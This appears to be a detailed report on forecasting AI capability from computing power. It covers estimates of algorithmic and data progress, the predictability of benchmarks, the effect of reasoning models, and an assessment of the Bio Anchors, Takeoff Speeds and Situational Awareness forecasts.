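A tenfold yearly improvement would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced such large gains.

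They trained small language models and removed or replaced one improvement at a time. Most individual changes saved less than half of the compute. Moving from an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, to a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total stayed below a factor of 100, compared with the 22,000 implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend.

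The explanation they propose is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If the reducible part of the loss falls as *C*⁻ᵃ for the old design and as *C*⁻ᵇ for the new one, with *b* larger than *a*, then the compute saved is

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

which rises with *C*. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one. They extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

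| Source of the gain | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

This comes to a factor of 2.1 a year. The first two rows, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions may therefore have come from developers scaling up two of them.

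The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same scale stays at a factor of 2, so by that comparison yearly progress is zero. A forecaster who applies a growth rate measured against an old design to a scaling curve fitted to modern transformers would count some of the benefit of compute twice.

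The evidence for the exact numbers is weak. The largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. But the basic finding is plausible, because the shift from Kaplan's recommendations to Hoffmann's also mattered more for larger models.

### How much comes from data

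None of the estimates from historical models can cleanly separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and increasingly to text that other models write for training.

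Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with models they trained themselves. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and combined old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data. At 1e19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is much less than the 44 that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give.

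The experiment is small, and its result may not carry over to leading models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully selected training data, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think efficiency was probably not the main benefit of better recipes, many of which kept very large training runs from failing. A test at 1e19 FLOP can't capture that benefit.

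Data matters for forecasts because improvements in data may have different limits from improvements in algorithms. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited. Synthetic data could get around this limit, but Patel and Han didn't test it.

The main estimates differ in what they measure as well as in their results:

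| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (*Rosetta Stone*) | Many benchmarks, best models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Catching up with older models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
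| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | depends on the comparison |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

Scher's range is for his overall guess of 20-fold. The narrow range in the last row covers only noise within the experiment, not uncertainty about larger models.

Epoch AI's review ends with its author's best guess that algorithmic progress, including improvements in post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That range seems about as precise as the evidence allows. The best guess is well above the two experimental estimates, which leave out post-training and cover only publicly known methods.

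### Is effective compute only a residual?

The most serious objection to compute-based models is that nobody observes effective compute. Forecasters observe physical compute and capability, and often set algorithmic progress to whatever value connects the two. If they re-estimate that value every year, the model can be made to fit any result.

The *Rosetta Stone* formula makes this easy to see. Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year. With *k* at 0.168, this adds 0.27 capability units, and algorithms get the credit for the rest:

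| Capability gain in the year | Left for algorithms | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 units | 0 | 1× (none) |
| 0.55 units | 0.28 | 5× |
| 0.80 units | 0.53 | 23× |

A near-halt in algorithmic progress and a huge acceleration would both fit. None of the three outcomes could count against the model.

Forecasters can respond by estimating algorithmic progress in advance or through separate experiments, then holding the estimate fixed as new results come in. Experiments answer part of the objection. Gundlach and colleagues, and separately Patel and Han, trained models using old and new methods with known amounts of compute, and the new methods performed better. At least some algorithmic progress is therefore real and not just a leftover from a fit. But both experiments tested methods already known to work, and both give lower rates of progress than the fits to historical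 models.

Estimates made in advance have had few proper tests, and the results are mixed. Epoch AI describes one check that compares GPT-3 (2020) with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the difference implies algorithmic progress of 2 to 5 times a year. That fits the threefold estimate from 2024, although the check covers only one pair of models on one test.

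GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fit much less well. They are 0.56 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, which at their average *k* is equivalent to about 28 times as much compute. The models came out a little over five months apart, and threefold yearly progress would account for a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. The 2024 estimate covered only pre-training, so it excluded the reasoning training behind much of this jump. But a forecast of the next year's best models based on that estimate would have been far too low.

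Scher made the clearest prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP. He predicted that within a year some model would roughly match its score on the same index using about 1.9e23 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9e22 to 1.9e24. That year has passed, but nobody seems to have published a result. Even a success would only be evidence of how much less compute is needed to match an existing model, not of how fast the best models are improving.

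For the frontier, the bigger problem is that a range of 2 to 50 times a year rules out very little. With fivefold growth in compute and the same *k*, it allows anything from 0.39 to 0.93 capability units a year. Ho and colleagues found that the actual pace was about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. The faster pace is well within the range and the slower one is only slightly below it, even though one is twice the other. Effective compute is a reasonable way to describe past progress, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict the pace.

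### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Compute-based forecasts multiply compute growth by gains from better algorithms, treating the two as independent. There are two reasons to doubt that they are, and the reasons have different implications if compute growth slows.

One is the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues describe. If an invention saves more compute in larger models, part of its benefit arrives only as models grow. When the largest training runs stop growing, that part of the benefit stops increasing, even if researchers remain just as productive.

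The other is that researchers need compute to find improvements. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Ideas can also fail at small scale and work at large scale. Reasoning training, for example, probably wouldn't have helped a model as weak as GPT-2. Developers therefore have to test promising ideas on large models, which is consistent with Denain and Wu's finding that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to things other than the final runs of released models. A freeze would do less damage here at first, because a developer whose fleet stopped growing could still run as many experiments as the year before, though each test at the largest scale would take up a good part of the fleet.

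The earlier example shows how much this matters. In it, spending and run length are frozen, and a capability needs a thousand times today's effective compute. Training compute grows by a factor of 1.49 a year instead of 5. The first row of the table repeats the earlier result, and in the other two rows algorithmic progress also slows from its threefold rate.

| How algorithmic progress responds | Effective compute, OOMs per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
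|---|---|---|
| It doesn't slow | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| Half of it slows in proportion to compute | 0.47 | 6.4 |
| All of it slows in proportion to compute | 0.29 | about 10 |

Without the freeze, the wait would be two and a half years. The freeze alone adds about two years, and full dependence adds nearly six more, so the assumption about algorithms matters more here than the freeze.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do. Reasoning training also improved models without a larger final run. But these examples only show progress without much growth in training compute. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute nearly doubled in 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and the leading developers have been adding compute throughout recent years,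 so no recent year shows how fast algorithms would improve if the compute for experiments stopped growing as well. The middle row seems a more sensible starting point than either extreme, although the choice of one half is a guess.

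## Whether computing power predicted test results

Curves that predict test scores from compute have worked fairly well for models built in the same way at different sizes. They worked much less well when developers changed how they used compute, as they did with the first reasoning models in September 2024. A forecast based on that year's usual assumptions would have underestimated later scores, and it would have been hard to do better than extending past scores by date.

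### Forecasts from smaller models

The best-documented forecast made in advance is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models with the same method as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their loss:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *C* is training compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without looking at partial results. The final loss was very close to the curve.

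OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

$$-\,\text{mean}\big(\log(\text{pass rate})\big) = \alpha C^{-\beta}$$

OpenAI recorded these predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

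This is good evidence that developers can predict some test results from compute, but weaker evidence that outsiders can do so several years ahead. OpenAI knew the training method and the size of the run, and was predicting only months ahead. The method also needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero can't be extrapolated. This rules out the tasks that no current model can do, which are usually the ones forecasters care about most.

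David Owen of Epoch AI tested a looser version of the idea in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). He took published results for models from many developers, set aside the results for the largest models, and predicted those from the rest. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for single tasks. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so 18 points is a large error for a fairly short forecast.

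In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying abilities explained nearly all the differences between their scores on standard benchmarks. Within a family of models, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained more ability than others from the same amount of compute. The researchers could predict from the abilities of weaker models how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of steps toward a goal.

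Forecasters struggle to predict how efficiently a model family will train before it exists. Ruan and colleagues estimate a family's efficiency from its own benchmark results. A developer that has tested a few small models can predict well how larger models in the same family will score, but someone who knows only the FLOP count of next year's model still has to guess how efficient its training will be.

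### Sudden jumps on single tasks

Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, partly because they sometimes stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then rise steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many examples. If such jumps were common and came without warning, forecasting capability from compute would be nearly impossible.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose that an answer consists of ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is

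$$p^{10}$$

When *p* rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, and when *p* reaches 95%, the score reaches 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score barely changes at first and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a rule that gives partial credit, most of the suddenness disappeared.

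This helps explain the jumps but makes them only somewhat easier to forecast. A user who needs a working program gets little from one that is 90% right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one. Predicting that score also requires a very precise estimate of per-token accuracy. On a ten-token answer, a forecaster who expects 90% accuracy per token when it is actually 95% will predict a score of 35% instead of 60%.

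Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer and other colleagues described in 2024. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the particular wrong answers listed, and that probability can rise or fall while the model gets better at predicting text in general. Averaging over many benchmarks smooths out much of this, which is a good reason to use an index such as the ECI. But an index can't show when a particular ability will become reliable. Ho and colleagues also note that their own index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet.

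### The faster rate since September 2024

The largest change in the recent record came with reasoning models, when progress sped up from 6 to 14 ECI points a year. On the day o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's trend line for models with reasoning training was also about 5 points above its line for models without it, so reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted most accurately. The line for reasoning models was two to three times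 as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, though there is little WeirdML data from before reasoning models to compare with. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. The other three measures lean heavily toward math and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so the acceleration may be smaller on work that is harder to check.

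The date of the change is less certain than its size. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with rates of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, because the analysis used a line with one bend, and such a line has to bend early to pass through a sudden jump later on. The method that Ho and colleagues used to find a similar break reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

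Later results have stayed close to the faster trend, which gives about 165 points when extended to early September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month. The model scored a record 170 on math benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

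Two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index. OpenAI launched Astra on November 17, 2026. A model on the trend line would have scored about 168 then, with a 90% interval of roughly 165 to 174. Small differences from the trend mean little because Epoch AI switched the ECI to a new statistical method on November 4, and refitting the index can shift every model's score slightly.

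### Would a compute-based model have foreseen it?

The ECI didn't exist in mid-2024, but it is possible to work out what a standard forecast from that time would have implied. It needs three numbers. Training compute was growing by about five times a year, and the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold, which makes effective compute grow by 15 times. The third number is the return to compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the average for Meta's Llama families converts to about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase. The forecast is then

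$$\log_{10}(15) \times 9.2 \approx 11 \text{ points a year}$$

The lowest and highest of the three Llama estimates give results of 8 and 13 points. Both are above the 6 points a year of the earlier models and below the 14 points of the reasoning models.

The forecast is too high for the first period at least partly because most leading models then used much less compute than the fivefold trend implied. It is too low for the second because reasoning training improved models faster than the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress allowed. To reach 14 points a year with the same return to compute, algorithmic progress would have to be six- to sevenfold a year. That rate is plausible, but nobody had a good reason to choose it in mid-2024.

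Some researchers had seen that developers could trade training compute for compute used when a system runs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained systems to play Hex and let them search for longer before each move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a system could play equally well with about 15 times less compute per move. A developer can also make up for less training with longer search. But the result didn't show when the same would work for language models or how much it would add to their scores.

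### How reasoning models use compute

Reasoning models use extra compute both in training and each time they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as math problems with known answers or code with automatic tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely.

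An invented example shows what the training costs. A model with *N* active parameters makes 64 attempts at one problem, each 10,000 tokens long. Writing a token takes about 2*N* FLOP and learning from it about 6*N*, so the problem costs

$$64 \times 10{,}000 \times 8N \approx 5 \times 10^{6} N \text{ FLOP}$$

The model gets 64 right-or-wrong grades from this compute. The same compute would cover about 850,000 tokens of ordinary pre-training, and the model can learn from each one.

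Reasoning at answer time uses extra compute on every question, and an answer with a hundred times as many tokens takes at least a hundred times as much. Training compute doesn't include any of this, which is another reason the size of the training run has become a worse guide to a model's scores.

The early gains from reinforcement learning were very cheap. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of DeepSeek-V3. V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch AI index and R1, released less than a month later, 139.7. By DeepSeek's own figures, the final V3 run cost about $5.6 million and the additional training for R1 about $300,000. At the Llama rate of return, gaining 6.6 points through pre-training would have taken about five times V3's compute. (Both figures leave out experiments, and R1 also gains from writing longer answers.)

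### Toby Ord's case that the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a series of essays in 2025 that reinforcement learning could not keep improving models with so little compute. He pointed out that a model learns very little from each attempt at a task, and estimated that reinforcement learning therefore provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

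*How Well Does RL Scale?* examines the charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. A hundredfold increase in compute at answer time raised the score on a math contest from about 20% to about 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only about half as much, so matching the full gain would take a ten-thousandfold increase. The paper estimates that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

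Developers could afford such steep increases only while reinforcement learning cost little compared with pre-training. After that, Ord argues, most progress has to come from longer answers, which make each use of a model more expensive. He expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that the extra cost of generating answers falls quickly. Later models reason more efficiently, so they soon show the same capability with shorter answers, and the price of each token also falls.

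Scores from OpenAI's models partly support both of them. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a version made for quick replies, scores 143.6. Much of the recent progress may therefore disappear when a model can't reason at length, although the two models may also differ in other ways, including size. The gap fits Ord's view that answer-time compute accounts for a large part of the gains.

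The Pro versions, which use still more compute per answer, fit Denain's account. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on the ECI in December 2025, and the ordinary GPT-5.4 passed it twelve weeks later. GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-5.4 Pro after only seven weeks, and GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of GPT-5.5 Pro after eleven weeks. The extra compute therefore gave the Pro versions a lead of two or three months. The ECI doesn't record how many tokens the newer models used, though, so some of them may have caught up by writing longer answers themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) does report a cost comparison from OpenAI, which claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

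Ord's argument about how much computing power reinforcement learning requires seems sound, but it doesn't show how fast scores will rise. He measured the returns from one early training method, and developers have had two years to find better ones. Since he wrote, the record on the ECI has risen from about 150 to at least 166, with no sign of slowing. His forecast concerns 2027 and later, so the rise is not yet evidence against it.

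### Compute or the calendar

Even when compute and scores rise together, the compute may not be what drives the scores. Training compute, research staff, data quality and experience have all grown steadily since 2020, so almost anything that increases with time will appear to predict capability. The problem is easy to write down. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds *K* points and that everything else adds *h* points a year. With compute growing by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, the yearly gain is

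$$0.70K + h = 14$$

Many pairs of *K* and *h* satisfy this equation and fit the past equally well, but their forecasts differ widely if compute growth slows. The last column below shows the case where training compute grows only 1.49 times a year, the rate at which chips get cheaper.

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points a year from everything else | Forecast if compute growth slows |
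|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 a year |
| 9.2 (Llama average) | 7.6 | about 9 a year |
| 20 | 0 | about 3.5 a year |

The top row is a forecast by date alone, in which compute makes no difference. In the bottom row, compute explains all progress, and the slower growth in compute would nearly stall it. Finding out which row is right requires cases in which compute varies independently of time, which more years of smooth growth can't provide.

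Families of models are one such case. A developer releases several sizes at about the same time, with similar methods and roughly the same training data, so compute rises approximately in proportion to the number of parameters. The gains below come from Epoch AI's scores.

| Family | Parameters | ECI gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 10.1 | 11 |
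| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 billion | 3.5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba) | 0.5 to 7 billion | 25.5 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba) | 7 to 32 billion | 6.5 | 10 |

Larger models score higher in every row, so compute has some effect. But in both families with two rows, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute is about half as large for the larger models. If that gain is only 5 points for the largest models, growing compute fivefold each year would add 3.5 points a year, a quarter of the recent rate. The evidence for this decline is thin, since the intervals for the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap and Qwen2.5-Coder is a specialized family. Still, these families are a reason to doubt the constant return that most compute-based models assume.

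Compute predicted scores much less well when the models came from different developers. Grok 4 used an estimated 5e26 FLOP and scored 146.9 in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out twelve weeks later, used less than a hundredth as much compute and scored 145.0. At the average rate of improvement for Llama models, that difference in compute would have produced a gap of about 19 points. Compute also failed to predict the order of two models from the same company, as GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

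The relationship between compute and scores may still partly hold. DeepSeek could learn from what others had published, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) train more aggressively toward benchmarks. A developer's total compute may also matter more than the compute used in its final training runs. But total compute doesn't consistently match scores either. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, runs the largest known AI data center, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Its Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 in August 2026, slightly below the 157.3 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had reached in July, almost certainly with far less compute.

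These cases make the middle row of the earlier table more plausible than either extreme. More compute improves the results of a given training method, but it explains little of the difference between developers. The record so far is not enough to tell how much of the 14 points a year depends on compute.

Simply extending past scores is therefore a strong alternative to a compute-based forecast. Ho and colleagues checked how this method would have done from the start of September 2024. They chose that date because it was about the worst possible one, just before reasoning models appeared. The method would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. A compute-based forecast has to do clearly better than that to justify its additional assumptions, and on test scores it hasn't yet. If it has an advantage, it should appear when compute growth changes sharply, which hasn't happened since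 the ECI's record began.

### The claim that scaling had ended

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that the leading developers were getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had leveled off. Some commentators concluded that AI progress was about to stall.

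The reports about pre-training were largely right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If it used about ten times GPT-4's compute, as OpenAI's numbering pattern suggests, the extra compute and two years of threefold algorithmic progress should together have added about 18 points. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points more than GPT-4. The 7-point shortfall is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in either model's score, and the calculation again assumes the Llama return to compute.

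The sceptics' conclusion about AI progress was wrong. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the reports, and the best ECI score rose by about 26 points between o1-mini and June 2026. The sceptics correctly identified a weakness in one way of using compute, but assumed that developers had no other. A compute-based forecaster could make the opposite mistake of treating the success of reasoning models as proof that more compute always works, when continued progress in late 2024 depended on developers finding a better way to use it.

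### How well forecasters did

Forecasters who made no formal use of compute set a useful standard for comparison. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about the best scores at the end of that year. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

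| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change. They were very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two, by 20 percentage points on Cybench. Many respondents who explained their answers had extended earlier trends or argued that reasoning models would suit a particular test. Respondents had an advantage over anyone forecasting in mid-2024 because OpenAI had already announced results for o3, its next reasoning model, though some answered before the survey included those results. Those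 who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later.

The same people predicted test scores well but were less accurate about demand for AI. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI's future, published one person's forecasts for the year. They covered an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, with about an 80% chance that AI could do each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. By mid-August, models had done two of the easier tasks, finishing Pokémon games and getting a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the harder tasks, producing a math paper good enough for a top journal, was a borderline case. AI agents had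 settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that they could write up the results well enough. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, and it was doubtful that one could organize even a child's birthday party.

The author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with math furthest ahead and logistics about on schedule. Most of the tasks were chosen partly because they are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The gap between math and logistics is similar to Epoch AI's finding, from its four measures of acceleration, that progress has been fastest where a computer can check the work.

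Models with high scores also fall short on a lot of ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

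## How Bio Anchors, Takeoff Speeds and Situational Awareness fared

Three influential forecasts used computing power to estimate when AI will be able to do most human work. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) gave a median in the early 2050s, Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds (2023) gave dates around 2040, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued for 2027. All three dates are still in the future, so only the assumptions behind them can be checked. Cotra and Davidson assumed much too little growth in effective compute. With faster growth, their models give dates in the early 2030s, but those dates are also untested, and the amount of compute that such AI needs is still a guess.

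### Bio Anchors: a threshold borrowed from biology

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute this would take. Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, took several estimates from biology and gave each a weight. Ahuja and Schmidt, who later re-examined one of these "anchors", count six:

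| Anchor | Compute needed to train transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain performs while growing up |
| Brain-sized network (three anchors) | What it takes to train a network about as powerful as a brain, if it learns from tasks lasting seconds, hours to weeks, or years |
| Genome | What it takes to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
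| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems performed over evolutionary history |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common central guess, it uses 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). GPT-4 used about 20 times as much and was not transformative, though Cotra gave this anchor little weight. At the other extreme is the evolution anchor. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts it at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, while an earlier summary of his gave 10⁴¹. Nearly all of that compute comes from nematodes (tiny worms).

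Most of the weight went to the brain-sized networks. In simplified form, their training compute is

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

where *F* is the compute the network uses per second of activity, *D* the number of pieces of feedback it needs, and *H* the horizon: how many seconds of activity it takes to find out whether the network is doing well. A network that learns from year-long tasks needs about 30 million times as much compute as one that learns from one-second tasks, a difference of 7.5 OOMs.

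Cotra then estimated how quickly developers would reach these thresholds. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, that this cost would double every two years after that, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. For algorithmic progress, she started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on transformative AI because researchers can't optimize directly for a task that no model can do yet, so she assumed a halving about every 32 months, or roughly a 1.3-fold improvement a year. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

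Bio Anchors gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a range from 2036 to 2100 (Alexander gives the median as 2053). By 2022 Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040.

### Takeoff Speeds: adding feedback

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept the assumption that capability rises continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Its main addition was a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up progress on chips and algorithms, and its success attracts more investment.

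Davidson's Takeoff Speeds report for Open Philanthropy focuses mainly on the transition from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the AI is capable enough and that developers have enough compute to run a copy in place of every person who does the task. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% milestone, a gap of 4 OOMs. He based this on several kinds of evidence, including how animal behavior changes with brain size. He placed full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which puts the 20% milestone at 10³² FLOP.

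In Takeoff Speeds, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year before AI makes much difference to the pace. At that rate, growing by four orders of magnitude would take ten years. The model covers that gap in three or four years because AI speeds up further AI progress, and it reaches full automation around 2040.

### Situational Awareness: extending the trend from GPT-4

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published his 165-page essay in June 2024. He expected physical compute and better algorithms to each add half an order of magnitude a year, so that effective compute would grow tenfold annually. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that make a model's existing abilities more usable, such as letting it reason at length, use tools or work on its own as an agent. Together, he expected these to produce a jump in the four years after GPT-4 comparable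 to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He therefore thought it strikingly plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner and Davidson disagree mostly about the threshold. Davidson's is 10³⁶ FLOP, 50 billion times what GPT-4 used. Aschenbrenner thought that a 10,000-fold increase, plus unhobbling, could be enough. His milestone may be somewhat easier than full automation, but unhobbling would still have to make up the factor of five million between the two estimates.

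### Which inputs were right

The table compares the assumptions with the measurements from earlier sections.

| Forecast | Input | Assumed | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.5× a year | Close |
| Bio Anchors | Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | about $500 million (Grok 4) | Within a factor of two |
| Bio Anchors | Length of training runs | No growth | 1.4× a year | Missed |
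| Bio Anchors | Algorithms | 1.3× a year | about 3× a year | Much too low |
| Takeoff Speeds | Training compute | 1.9× a year | 5× a year | Much too low |
| Takeoff Speeds | Algorithms | 1.3× a year | about 3× a year | Much too low |
| *Situational Awareness* | Training compute | 3.2× a year | 5× a year | Somewhat low |
| *Situational Awareness* | Algorithms | 3.2× a year | about 3× a year | About right |
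| *Situational Awareness* | Unhobbling | No rate given | No agreed measure | Can't be graded |

Cotra's spending forecast was impressive for 2020, when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. Davidson's figure for training compute combines three annual growth rates: 3% for the world economy, 19% for the share of it that goes to chips, and 55% for the share of chips used to train AI. Multiplied together, they give growth of 1.9 times a year. He also capped the share of chips used for training at 10%, so physical compute would have grown only about 1.25 times a year after 2029.

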